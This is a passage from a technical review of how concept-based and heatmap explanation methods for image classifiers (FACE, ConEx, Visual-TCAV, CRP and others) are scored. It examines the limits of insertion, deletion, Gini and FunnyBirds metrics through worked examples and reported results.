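| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.916, 0.886, 0.974 | 0.346, 0.646, 0.882 | 0.605, 0.805, 0.947 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.883, 0.861, 0.971 | 0.632, 0.691, 0.894 | 0.623, 0.874, 0.947 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.906, 0.764, 0.974 | 0.485, 0.571, 0.905 | 0.622, 0.874, 0.949 |
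| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.910, 0.953, 0.971 | 0.365, 0.604, 0.635 | 0.662, 0.901, 0.928 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.858, 0.960, 0.978 | 0.385, 0.592, 0.649 | 0.728, 0.911, 0.932 |

FACE has the best score in every cell. In the first row, ICE's importance is as concentrated as if it were split equally among 11.6 concepts, compared with 4.1 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE. On COCO, the figure for FACE is 1.3, so a single concept holds nearly all the importance.

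Much of this may come from FACE starting its search with a singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, instead of random numbers. With a random start on the ImageNet class "golf", C-Gini fell from 0.95 to 0.68 and C-Del from 0.92 to 0.39. Both drops are larger than any gap between FACE and CRAFT in the table.

One possible reason is that, when no activation is negative, the first pattern in such a decomposition is close to the average activation. That concept would contain most of what golf pictures have in common. Deleting it would ruin almost every prediction, as deleting the "always-on" concepts did in FaCT. All three scores would be excellent, but a reader would learn little more than that the picture looks like golf.

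The evidence for the added term is mixed. On ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 for every λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and larger values made it worse. The term is practically switched off at 10⁻²⁵, so it seems to have had no effect at 10⁻⁵ either. The ImageNet and COCO experiments that varied the number of concepts used λ = 10⁻⁵.

However, replacing the term with the squared difference between the logits lowered C-Del from 0.891 to 0.824, which suggests that the term does influence the result. On CelebA, where λ was 10⁵, FACE's divergence with the ResNet-34 was 0.021, a fifth of CRAFT's. Comparing FACE with ordinary NMF from the same starting point would show how much the term contributes.

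High scores also don't show whether FACE found the right concepts. For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT highlights hair, ICE the forehead and FACE facial features, and the researchers conclude that the network relies on the face. That could be true, since people with grey hair tend to have older faces, but their evidence is FACE's better scores, which a broad concept covering most of the portrait could also achieve. They list the lack of a study with people as a limitation.

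### Scores that rise with the number of concepts

The researchers also varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. C-Ins and C-Del improved sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off, while C-Gini kept rising. They suggest that activations become more selective with more concepts. However, C-Gini measures importances, not activations.

Part of the improvement comes from the formulas. C-Gini is the standard Gini index, so its maximum is 1 − 1/n, even though the paper describes 1 as the score for a single important concept. C-Del adds up the accuracy lost after each of the n deletions and divides by n + 1, so it can't exceed n/(n + 1), even if the first deletion makes every prediction wrong. C-Ins normally starts from an accuracy of zero, and the trapezoid rule then limits it to 1 − 1/(2n).

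| Number of concepts | Highest C-Ins | Highest C-Del | Highest C-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An explanation that put all the evidence into one concept would score exactly these maximums. Its scores would rise quickly up to 25 concepts and more slowly after that, even though the explanation had not improved.

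The maximum also explains why C-Ins separates good methods poorly. FACE's scores are between 0.969 and 0.978, so there is almost no room above them. In the earlier comparison on retinal photographs, LAD and three other methods all scored 0.980, which is the maximum for 25 concepts if that study used the same formula.

The low C-Del scores on CelebA may have a similar cause. Once every concept is gone, the head has only its constant terms left and assigns every portrait to the same class, so it is still right about a quarter of the time. If that class keeps its full accuracy throughout the deletions, the average C-Del can't exceed about 0.72. FACE's scores of 0.635 and 0.649 look much better against that maximum. The researchers instead think the scores are low because a classifier with only four classes relies on fewer features.

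### Sparse heatmaps

In the experiments with HSIC's grid, sharper heatmaps did better on deletion and worse on insertion. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) reports the same pattern in a test of eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which produce sparse maps of scattered pixels, did better on deletion, while RISE and Grad-CAM, which produce broad patches, did better on insertion.

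Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the scattered maps and reran the tests to find out whether sparsity was responsible. The table also includes ROAD, the deletion test that fills each missing pixel from its neighbours.

| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.213 |
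| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.185 |
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 |

Blurring a map improved insertion and worsened deletion for both methods, although it adds no information about the network. It hardly changed how often the highest-ranked pixel fell on the object. Convolutional filters respond to connected regions, so restoring scattered pixels activates them only weakly, but removing very few of the pixels with the largest gradients can disrupt the prediction.

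ROAD also removes the top pixels, but blurring improved ROAD scores, probably because ROAD can easily fill in an isolated missing pixel from its surroundings. Integrated Gradients therefore had the best deletion score of all eight methods but the second-worst ROAD score.

Vandersmissen and Oramas also found that, within each method, photographs with good insertion scores tended to have poor deletion scores, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.72. They conclude that the two tests reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation, but differences between photographs could produce the same pattern. When the network is confident about a photograph, both curves tend to be higher, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score regardless of the map. The blurring experiment avoids this problem because it compares maps of the same photographs.

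### When a long list buries the right concept

Sparsity can also help a method find the right concepts, as Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. They explained classifiers that recognise types of cancer from microscope slides. A program first cuts the slides into thousands of small tiles. A vision-language model, which represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, then compares each tile with 989 terms such as "clear cytoplasm".

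The dense version of their method scores every term by the similarity between its vector and the tile's. The sparse version uses a procedure called SpLiCE to rebuild the tile's vector z from a few terms with non-negative weights x, by minimising

‖Cx − z‖² + 2λ‖x‖₁,

where the columns of C are the vectors of the terms and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the weights. The penalty on this sum makes the terms compete. Once "clear cytoplasm" accounts for part of the tile's vector, a similar term such as "clear nucleus" adds little and tends to get a weight of zero.

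A language model turned the resulting concepts into a short description of each class and compared it with one approved by a pathologist. Over 11 classes, the dense version's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.11, not significantly different from the 0.09 for random terms. Keeping only the 25 highest similarities per tile raised the score to 0.31. SpLiCE also kept about 25 concepts but reached 0.47, so how a method selects concepts matters as well as how many it keeps.

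Lazard and colleagues also developed a faster version, SCOPE, which applies SpLiCE once to a whole slide. Its descriptions were most accurate with about 25 concepts per slide. With fewer, the concepts were more often correct but important features were missing, and with more, the important ones were hard to pick out from the rest. The best number for individual classes ranged from 2 to 100, so no single level of sparsity suits them all.

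To see why the dense scores did so badly, the researchers chose 200 concepts and, for each one, collected 200 tiles that showed it and 200 that did not. They measured how well every term in the bank separated the two groups, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a tile with the concept scores higher than a tile without it (0.5 is no better than guessing). With the dense scores, an average of 83 terms per concept had an AUROC of at least 0.65. With SpLiCE only 1.9 did, but the AUROC of the correct term fell from 0.731 to 0.582. The sparse scores therefore led to better explanations even though they were worse at detecting individual concepts.

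Lazard and colleagues used a simulation to show that spurious concepts can push the true one down the ranking. They generated artificial slides with 989 concept scores per tile. One true concept differed between two classes, a varying number of spurious concepts also predicted the class with an average AUROC of about 0.7, and the rest were noise. They trained a classifier on these scores and checked where the true concept ranked, repeating each setting 100 times.

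When the true concept had an AUROC of 0.75 and there were at least 15 spurious concepts, the true concept's mean reciprocal rank was 0.3 or less. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank, so a concept that always ranked third would score 0.33. Real concepts with a similar AUROC often had more than 50 competing concepts when the researchers used dense scores.

The simulation doesn't show that the long lists were unfaithful. Its spurious concepts predicted the class, so the classifier may have used them, and an explanation that ranked them first could have been faithful. The "true" concept was true of the disease, but not necessarily of how the classifier made its predictions. The 11 descriptions have the same limitation, because they record what pathologists know about each cancer, not what the classifiers relied on.

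### Counting only the correct concepts

*Clarity* tests sparse concepts against human annotations of each image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied concept bottleneck models, which first score a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. They define three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive in an image.
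- Precision is the share of active concepts that the annotations confirm.
- Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

The Clarity score is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

A harmonic mean is low if any of the values it averages is low. This matters, for example, for two models that Panousis and Marcos trained on photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 possible attributes. Both models used the same technique to make the concepts sparse, but one took its concept scores from CLIP and the other from a predictor trained on the annotations.

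| Source of concept scores | Sparsity | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.764 | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.775 | 0.72 |

The models are almost equal in sparsity and accuracy. But the CLIP model activates about 14 attributes per photograph, of which only two or three are correct. It can still recognise the species because the score for "red bill", for example, may carry useful information about something other than a red bill. The explanation then lists the scores the model used, but under the wrong names.

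Clarity has the same problem as the Gini index, because its sparsity term depends on the length of the concept list. Ten active concepts give a sparsity of 0.97 on the bird dataset but 0.90 on the study's other dataset, which has 102 attributes. Clarity also needs annotations for every image, which few collections have.

Panousis and Marcos then asked 50 people to look at the active concepts for 30 images each and judge whether the model had classified each image correctly. They averaged the answers for each model and called the result trust. Trust had a correlation of 0.975 with Clarity and 0.940 with precision alone. Its correlation with sparsity was only moderate, and they could not detect one after accounting for Clarity. A short list of concepts did not by itself persuade people that the model was right, although their answers measure the plausibility of the explanations, not their faithfulness.

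## How are methods that produce both concepts and heatmaps scored?

Some methods give every concept a heatmap, because a list of active concepts doesn't show where in the photograph the network found each one. Such an explanation can locate a concept correctly but be wrong about how much it mattered, so researchers score these methods with both pixel tests and concept tests.

### Giving each concept a location

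*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* presents Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). CRP treats each channel of a layer (the output of one learned filter at every location) as a concept. To produce a heatmap for one channel, it runs LRP's backward pass as far as that layer, sets the relevance of every other channel there to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The heatmaps of all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap, and the values in one channel's heatmap add up to its contribution to the score.

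For a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap was brightest on the head. CRP ranked a dotted texture as the most relevant concept and located it on the body.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) starts from concepts that a user chooses, such as stripes, and illustrates with about 30 images each. The concept vector is the average activation for these images minus the average for random ones. Averaging this vector over all locations gives one weight per channel. To draw the concept map, the method adds up the weighted channels at each location and sets negative totals to zero. The map shows where the network detects the concept, regardless of class.

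The concept's attribution is a separate number that estimates how much the stripes contributed to a class. Visual-TCAV applies Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations, multiplies the result by the channel weights and the concept map, and sums the products. When a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. Unlike CRP's attributions, these don't add up to the class score, because evidence from the same wheel can count toward both "car" and "wheel".

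Methods based on matrix factorization produce heatmaps more directly. LAD, from *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, plots each concept's coefficient at every location of the layer.

### How ConEx builds its map

ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, combines channel weights like those of Visual-TCAV with LRP, and finds its concepts automatically. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, and GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that accepts text prompts, looks for them in photographs. ConEx keeps attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. It then works as follows:

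1. **Concept vector.** Average the activations of 100 image segments that show the concept, and subtract the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. Averaging over locations gives one weight per channel.
2. **Presence map.** At each location, add up the weighted channels and set negative totals to zero. Rescale the result so that 1 means the concept is as strong as in a typical example.
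3. **Multiplication by relevance.** Compute the LRP relevance of each channel for the class, add it up using the positive channel weights, and multiply by the presence map.
4. **Weighting.** Black out the region where the presence map is above its own average. If the class probability falls from p to p′, the concept's weight is (p − p′)/p.
5. **Summation.** Multiply each concept's map by its weight and add the maps together.

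Suppose the hornbill photograph has three locations. Blacking out the "yellow beak" region lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, which gives a weight of 0.67. Blacking out the "black plumage" region lowers it to 0.72, which gives a weight of 0.20.

| Quantity | Beak | Body | Foliage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of "yellow beak" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Relevance of its channels | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
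| Presence of "black plumage" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Relevance of its channels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Final map | 3.35 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The multiplication removes relevance from places where the concept is absent, such as the foliage. The weighting then widens the gap between the beak and the body from less than threefold to nearly sevenfold.

### Results on the pixel and concept tests

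Insertion and deletion need a single ranking of the pixels, so Elisha and colleagues ran them on the final map. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.11 on insertion and 8.49 on deletion, with areas given in percent. The best of eight pixel methods, IIA (iterated integrated attributions), scored 58.03 and 9.53. IIA is related to Integrated Gradients, and some of the ConEx researchers also worked on it. Grad-CAM scored 54.81 and 12.74.

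ConEx scored best on both the insertion and deletion tests for all nine combinations of three datasets and three convolutional networks. Its lead over IIA was small, at 0.5 to 1.3 points on insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 on deletion, and the paper gives no margins of error.

These scores don't depend on the concepts' names. If ConEx swapped the labels "yellow beak" and "black plumage", both scores would stay the same.

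Elisha and colleagues also take the scores to confirm that ConEx excludes spurious correlations. Excluding them is an advantage only if the network doesn't rely on them. For the network that recognises huskies by the snow, ConEx can highlight the snow only if "snow" is on its list of husky attributes. Snow is unlikely to pass the filtering, which compares the concepts' regions with the outline of the object.

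The concept tests hid or revealed whole concepts in 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell lists the scores for ACE, ICE, MCD and ConEx, in that order.

| Network | C-Insertion (higher is better) | C-Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.89, 43.74, 48.16, 51.20 | 10.82, 11.28, 9.56, 8.74 |
| DenseNet121 | 44.63, 43.58, 47.92, 51.37 | 10.93, 11.41, 9.48, 8.66 |
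| ConvNeXt | 44.75, 43.62, 48.03, 51.44 | 10.87, 11.36, 9.59, 8.72 |
| Vision transformer, base | 30.97, 30.18, 33.23, 35.33 | 13.15, 13.70, 11.93, 10.35 |
| Vision transformer, small | 30.08, 29.31, 32.27, 34.30 | 13.31, 13.87, 12.34, 10.51 |

ConEx leads on every network, by a wider margin than it had over IIA on pixel insertion. On the convolutional networks, ACE again used one TCAV ranking per class, while MCD had a ranking for each image. On the transformers, every method used TCAV scores and ConEx still led, so its advantage doesn't depend on better importance scores. It could depend on concept size, because the protocol follows ACE's in counting concepts rather than pixels, which can favour larger concepts.

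All four methods did much worse on the transformers. Elisha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working with patches. A transformer's layers mix information from all over the image, so the activations at one patch no longer describe only that patch. The cruder TCAV ranking and differences in how the networks react to hidden regions may also have contributed. ConEx doesn't produce heatmaps for transformers, so these results concern only its concept vectors.

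### Two checks on the concept vectors

Elisha and colleagues also propose two measures computed directly from the vectors, without removing anything. Both use the cosine between two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Vector-Concept Match (VCM) measures whether a concept's vector v points towards new examples of the concept. It is the average of cos(v, h(x)) over held-out segments x that show the concept. Concept-Class Match (CCM) measures whether moving along v would raise the class score. It is the average of cos(v, ∇f), where ∇f is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations.

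In the earlier hornbill example, "yellow beak" had the vector (1, 0, 1). If a new beak segment has activations (3, 0, 1), its VCM is 0.89. The gradient is the class weights, (2, 0.1, 1). This gives a CCM of 0.95 for "yellow beak" and 0.04 for "foliage", whose vector is (0, 1, 0).

On a ResNet50, ConEx had a VCM of 0.68, ahead of MCD (0.56), ACE (0.53) and ICE (0.49). Its CCM was 28.01, compared with 23.04 for ACE, 21.38 for ICE and 20.22 for MCD. The paper evidently multiplies CCM by 100, since a cosine can't exceed 1.

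VCM has no term for segments that lack the concept, so a useless vector can score well. Suppose beak segments have average activations of (6, 5, 5) and all other segments (4, 5, 5). The difference, (2, 0, 0), isolates what is special about beaks, but its cosine with the beak average is only 0.65. The vector (1, 1, 1) doesn't distinguish beaks from other segments, yet it scores 0.996. ConEx uses differences, so this flaw doesn't explain its lead. But the researchers encoded the held-out segments with ConEx's own masking procedure, which probably favors vectors built the same way.

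CCM has a different bias, toward broad concepts. It reaches 1 only when the concept vector points in the same direction as the gradient, in which case the concept is the whole class. If k concepts at right angles to one another shared the gradient equally, each would score 1/√k, so a CCM of 0.28 corresponds to about 13 such concepts. A method that put the entire hornbill into one concept could therefore score higher than one that separated the beak from the plumage.

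### FunnyBirds

None of the measures so far compares explanations with a known correct answer. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides an approximate correct answer by using the computer-generated birds described earlier, whose parts a renderer can remove cleanly. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of the five parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not give the network an unfamiliar kind of image.

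Evaluators must first convert most explanations into part scores. For a heatmap, the usual rule is to add up the values inside each part and count the part as important if its total exceeds a threshold. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) gives an example in which the beak scores 488 and the eyes score 74, which is below the threshold. The evaluator chooses both the rule and the threshold, and adding up values tends to favour large parts.

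Hesse and colleagues then compute three scores between 0 and 1:

- Completeness rewards an explanation if the parts it marks as important are enough to identify the species, if keeping only those parts preserves the prediction, and if removing them changes it. Half of the score depends on not marking parts or background objects that make little difference.
- Correctness compares the order of the part scores with the drops in the class score when the renderer removes each part alone. It equals ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation.
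- Contrastivity compares explanations for two other species that each share two parts with the bird. The explanation for each species should give more importance to the parts that species shares.

The table lists FunnyBirds scores and ImageNet pixel insertion scores, all for a ResNet50. The FunnyBirds scores for Integrated Gradients come from Hesse and colleagues, and all other scores come from Elisha and colleagues.

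| Method | Pixel insertion | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.11 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| IIA | 58.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Score-CAM | 56.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Ablation-CAM | 56.31 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 53.96 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.12 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

On FunnyBirds, Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx only with the five methods that had done best on the pixel tests. This left out Integrated Gradients, whose completeness and contrastivity scores in an earlier paper were higher than ConEx's. Comparing scores across the two papers is approximate, since their results for Grad-CAM and RISE differ by up to 0.10. Still, Integrated Gradients has two of the best scores on FunnyBirds despite ranking near the bottom on pixel insertion, so the pixel tests were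 a poor way to choose the competitors.

ConEx also had an advantage because it received as its concepts the five bird parts that FunnyBirds scores, while the pixel methods received no such list. The benchmark therefore tested how ConEx locates and weights given concepts, but not whether it can discover them.

Its correctness of 0.64 means an average rank correlation of only 0.28. Suppose the true order of importance is beak, tail, wings, feet, eyes. An explanation that ranks them wings, tail, feet, beak, eyes has a correlation of 0.30, even though it puts the most important part fourth. Hesse and colleagues found that every method they examined was weak on correctness, and they suggest that a heatmap may be too crude a picture of the network. They determine the "true" order by removing one part at a time, which misses cases where either of two parts would have been enough for the network's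 prediction.

### Scoring one concept at a time

ConEx can be scored with the pixel tests because it merges its concept maps into one, but Visual-TCAV can't, because each of its maps covers only the concept that the user chose. Suppose the user asks about "foliage" in the hornbill photograph, and the map correctly highlights the leaves. A deletion test would black out the leaves first, which more than doubled the deletion area in the earlier four-patch example. The map would therefore score very badly even though it located the foliage correctly. Even a "yellow beak" map would lose points, because all the pixels outside the beak would have a value of zero and the test would remove them in an arbitrary order.

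Elisha and colleagues acknowledge this and put concept vectors built by Visual-TCAV's procedure into ConEx's pipeline instead of testing Visual-TCAV's maps directly. The pipeline then located, weighted and summed the concepts as usual. This hybrid scored 56.98 on insertion and 10.61 on deletion, while ConEx scored 59.21 and 8.34 in the same comparison. The adjustment makes the test possible, but it replaces Visual-TCAV's own attributions with ConEx's weights and LRP, so the scores compare only the two ways of building concept vectors, rather than the full explanation methods.

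De Santis and colleagues designed a test for single concepts. They remove one concept from the activations in ten equal steps and record the class score after each step. At every location, they subtract only the amount by which the concept exceeds its average in random images, so the baseline is a typical level of the concept rather than zero.

The deletion test covered 49 pairs of concepts and classes, with 200 images per pair. For a ResNet50V2, the area under the deletion curve was 14.23 for each class's highest-ranked concept, 18.37 for the second and 18.87 for the third. These areas imply that removing the whole concept left average class scores of 10.00, 17.88 and 18.85 respectively, so only the top concept made much difference to the score.

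The order of the attributions matched the order of the deletion areas perfectly in three of the four networks, and the average correlation in the fourth was 0.75. But each class had at most three concepts, and a random order of three would match perfectly one time in six. The agreement is also less surprising at the last layer, where the head is often linear and most reasonable importance scores coincide. De Santis and colleagues point out that insertion adds no information, because its curve is the deletion curve in reverse.

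*CE-FAM* (2025) also gives each concept a region and a contribution, and it introduces a separate metric for the accuracy of the regions.

### Networks with a planted shortcut

Another way to score single concepts is to train a network so that the researchers know which concept it uses. De Santis and colleagues trained networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a coloured letter added to between 0% and 100% of the images. They then put the wrong letters on test images, and if accuracy collapsed, the network had relied on the letters. Visual-TCAV's attributions mostly followed these changes in accuracy, while TCAV gave high scores to both the letter and the object in most of the networks.

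The network trained only on tagged images unexpectedly ignored the zebras' "Z" and classified any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of nearly zero, but a researcher who assumed from the dataset's design that the network used the "Z" would have marked this wrong.

The team then showed explanations to GPT-5 and asked whether the letter or the object mattered more. GPT-5's answers were correct 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with Integrated Gradients. The task favoured Visual-TCAV, whose explanations named both candidates and included a number for each, so GPT-5 only had to compare two numbers.

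The CRP paper reports a similar test with people. One network was trained to use a black border around the image and another to ignore it, and participants judged whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants detected the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the second-best method, the figures were 75% and 53%. Participants nevertheless rated CRP's explanations the least clear. Each group had 25 people.

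### When the explanation uses the test

ConEx sets its concept weights using part of the procedure that a pixel deletion test later uses to score it. Its fourth step blacks out a concept's region and measures how far the probability falls, and the deletion test does the same with the highest-ranked region. In the hornbill example, the beak gets a high weight because blacking it out lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30. That weight puts the beak at the top of the ranking, so the test blacks it out first and the probability again falls to about 0.30.

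This problem also arises with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses Value Zeroing, which zeroes features and measures the effect on the prediction. In theory, such a method should get the best possible insertion and deletion scores whenever the tests record changes in probability. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that when a metric works much like the explainer, the score measures their similarity rather than faithfulness. It credits this point to *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which urged researchers to stop trying to improve results on unreliable tests.

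*BEE* (2024), an earlier heatmap method by some of ConEx's authors, uses the test score as a reward to learn which baselines produce the best maps. It does this separately for each metric.

A good deletion score is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful when the explanation itself uses interventions, because the test is then less independent of the method. This matters most when the lead is only about one point. Using interventions is still legitimate, since the drop in probability is information about the network. ConEx's weights also don't fully determine its deletion score, because they come from covering whole regions one at a time, while the test removes pixels cumulatively.

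The simplest check would be to give every concept the same weight and rerun the tests, but Elisha and colleagues don't report doing this. They did replace the black fill with noise, blur and patches of other photographs, and ConEx still outperformed the other methods. However, they changed the fill in both the weighting step and the tests, so the two may have remained similar.

Some of the overlap remains in FunnyBirds. When the concepts are bird parts, ConEx weights the beak by how much the probability falls when the beak's region is blacked out, while correctness depends on how much the class score falls when the renderer removes the beak. These are two estimates of nearly the same quantity, so a correlation of 0.28 is surprisingly low. Either blacking out a region is a poor substitute for removing the part, or the other steps change how the parts are ranked.

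Elisha and colleagues also replaced LRP in the third step with other heatmap methods. The table compares each method alone with its version inside ConEx, on ImageNet with a ResNet50.

| Source of relevance | Insertion alone | Insertion in ConEx | Deletion alone | Deletion in ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |
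| LRP | not reported | 59.21 | not reported | 8.34 |

ConEx improves every method's scores, and it helps the weakest most. For the three methods scored both alone and inside ConEx, insertion scores span almost 11 points alone and 2 points inside ConEx. The choice of heatmap therefore matters much less than ConEx's other steps.

The table can't show which of those steps is responsible. Part of SHAP's gain on insertion may come from smoothing, since the presence maps are coarse and SHAP's own maps tend to be scattered. But in the blurring experiment by Vandersmissen and Oramas, smoothing helped insertion and hurt deletion. Here deletion improved by almost 6 points, so something else must contribute, possibly the concept regions or the deletion-like weights.

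A control test could replace the concepts' regions with arbitrary segments of the same size, weighted by the same drop in probability. If the scores rose just as much, the gains would have little to do with concepts such as beaks or plumage.

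## What do concept-level tests show that pixel tests cannot?

A pixel test uses only an explanation's ranking of the pixels. Two explanations with the same ranking get the same score, even if they give different reasons for the prediction. This matters when two concepts occupy the same part of a photograph, as "yellow" and "curved" do on a hornbill's beak.

### Two concepts on one beak

Suppose the network's head is linear and the hornbill score is 5, of which "yellow" contributes 4 and "curved" contributes 1. Explanation A reports these contributions correctly, while explanation B swaps them. Each explanation makes its heatmap by spreading each concept's contribution evenly over the beak and adding the two resulting maps, so A and B have identical heatmaps. The table shows the class score before any removal and after each of two removals. Pixel deletion removes the beak and then the rest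 of the photograph.

| Test | Scores for A | Area for A | Scores for B | Area for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deletion | 5, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 5, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Concept deletion in image space | 5, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 5, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Concept deletion in concept space | 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 | 5, 4, 0 | 3.25 |

Blacking out the beak removes its colour and its shape together, so neither the pixel test nor the image-space concept test can distinguish A from B. The concept-space test sets one coefficient to zero at a time and gives A the better score.

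Kumar and Ahuja classify deletion tests by where they remove a concept. The tests of CRAFT and *FACE* can separate A from B because they work inside the network, unlike those of ACE, HU-MCD and ConEx, which hide pixels.

In real networks, a colour can contribute its own share of the score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced 4.3% of a "school bus" score to a concept for yellow in an early layer. A heatmap would be bright on the bodywork whether yellow supplied 4% of the score or 90%, so it could not show how much the colour contributed.

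Pixel tests also score each photograph separately, so they can't show whether a concept means the same thing in different photographs. A "yellow beak" concept might respond to beaks in half of the photographs and to fruit in the rest, and each heatmap could still get a good deletion score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues check for this with their C²-score, which uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, to describe whatever the concept's heatmap highlights in each photograph. The score is the average similarity of these descriptions across pairs of photographs, minus the similarity for a random concept with random heatmaps. The score depends on how DINOv2 represents images, and it doesn't measure whether the classifier's output depends on the concept.

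Even a concept-space test doesn't check the names, because it works with the directions alone. Checking the names takes people or annotated images.

### When only the concept vectors change

Elisha and colleagues ran an experiment in which pixel and concept tests rank the same methods differently. They replaced ConEx's concept vectors with ones built by the procedures of ACE, ICE and MCD, kept the rest of the pipeline, and ran the pixel tests on the resulting heatmaps. The table shows those results alongside concept-test results for the original methods, all on ImageNet with a ResNet50.

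| Method | Pixel insertion (vectors in ConEx) | Pixel deletion (vectors in ConEx) | C-Insertion (original method) | C-Deletion (original method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 57.45 | 9.58 | 44.89 | 10.82 |
| ICE | 57.92 | 9.83 | 43.74 | 11.28 |
| MCD | 58.16 | 10.22 | 48.16 | 9.56 |
| ConEx | 59.21 | 8.34 | 51.20 | 8.74 |

ACE scores better than MCD on pixel deletion but worse on C-Deletion. The gap of 0.64 on pixel deletion is probably not chance, because the paper gives pixel deletion scores from two separate runs for four heatmap methods, including ConEx, and each method's two scores differ by at most 0.15. But MCD scores better than ACE on pixel insertion, as it does on the concept tests, so the table doesn't show a clean split between pixel and concept tests.

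The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the pixel columns compare ways of building vectors inside one pipeline, while the concept columns compare whole methods, each with its own concepts and importance scores. ACE's single ranking per class could by itself explain why MCD did better in the concept tests.

Concepts that share pixels also can't explain the reversal, because this version of C-Deletion hides regions of the image. To learn whether the type of test changes the ranking, researchers would have to run both tests on the same four variants, with the same concepts and weights, and include a test that changes coefficients.

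### What concept tests have revealed about classifiers

ACE's concept ranking placed jerseys above the ball in importance for basketball photographs. A heatmap that was bright on the players' torsos would not show whether the network responded to jerseys, bodies or poses.

That ranking came from TCAV scores, which measure sensitivity rather than the effect of removing a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues provide some independent support with images stitched together from each class's top concepts. They concluded that the network could recognise basketball from the jerseys alone and a king snake from its pattern alone. Each stitched image combined four concepts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the jersey, but it does show that the network can often recognise a class without the normal arrangement of its parts. Pixel insertion couldn't have shown this, because it restores every pixel to its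 original place.

Grobrügge and colleagues used HU-MCD to find a possible shortcut. One of the concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs for the camera. A heatmap of a single photograph might highlight some fingers, but a reader would have to compare many heatmaps to notice the pattern. Finding the concept shows that hands recur in the photographs and that the network represents them. Researchers would have to remove the concept and measure the drop in the frog score to show that the score depends on hands.

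In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the features a network detects from those it needs for its prediction. They took the units that feed the last layer and added their contributions to the class scores, largest first, until the original prediction returned. The median number of units needed per photograph was 1 for a ResNet-50, 3 for a vision transformer, 4 for ConvNeXt and 7 for Swin, another kind of transformer.

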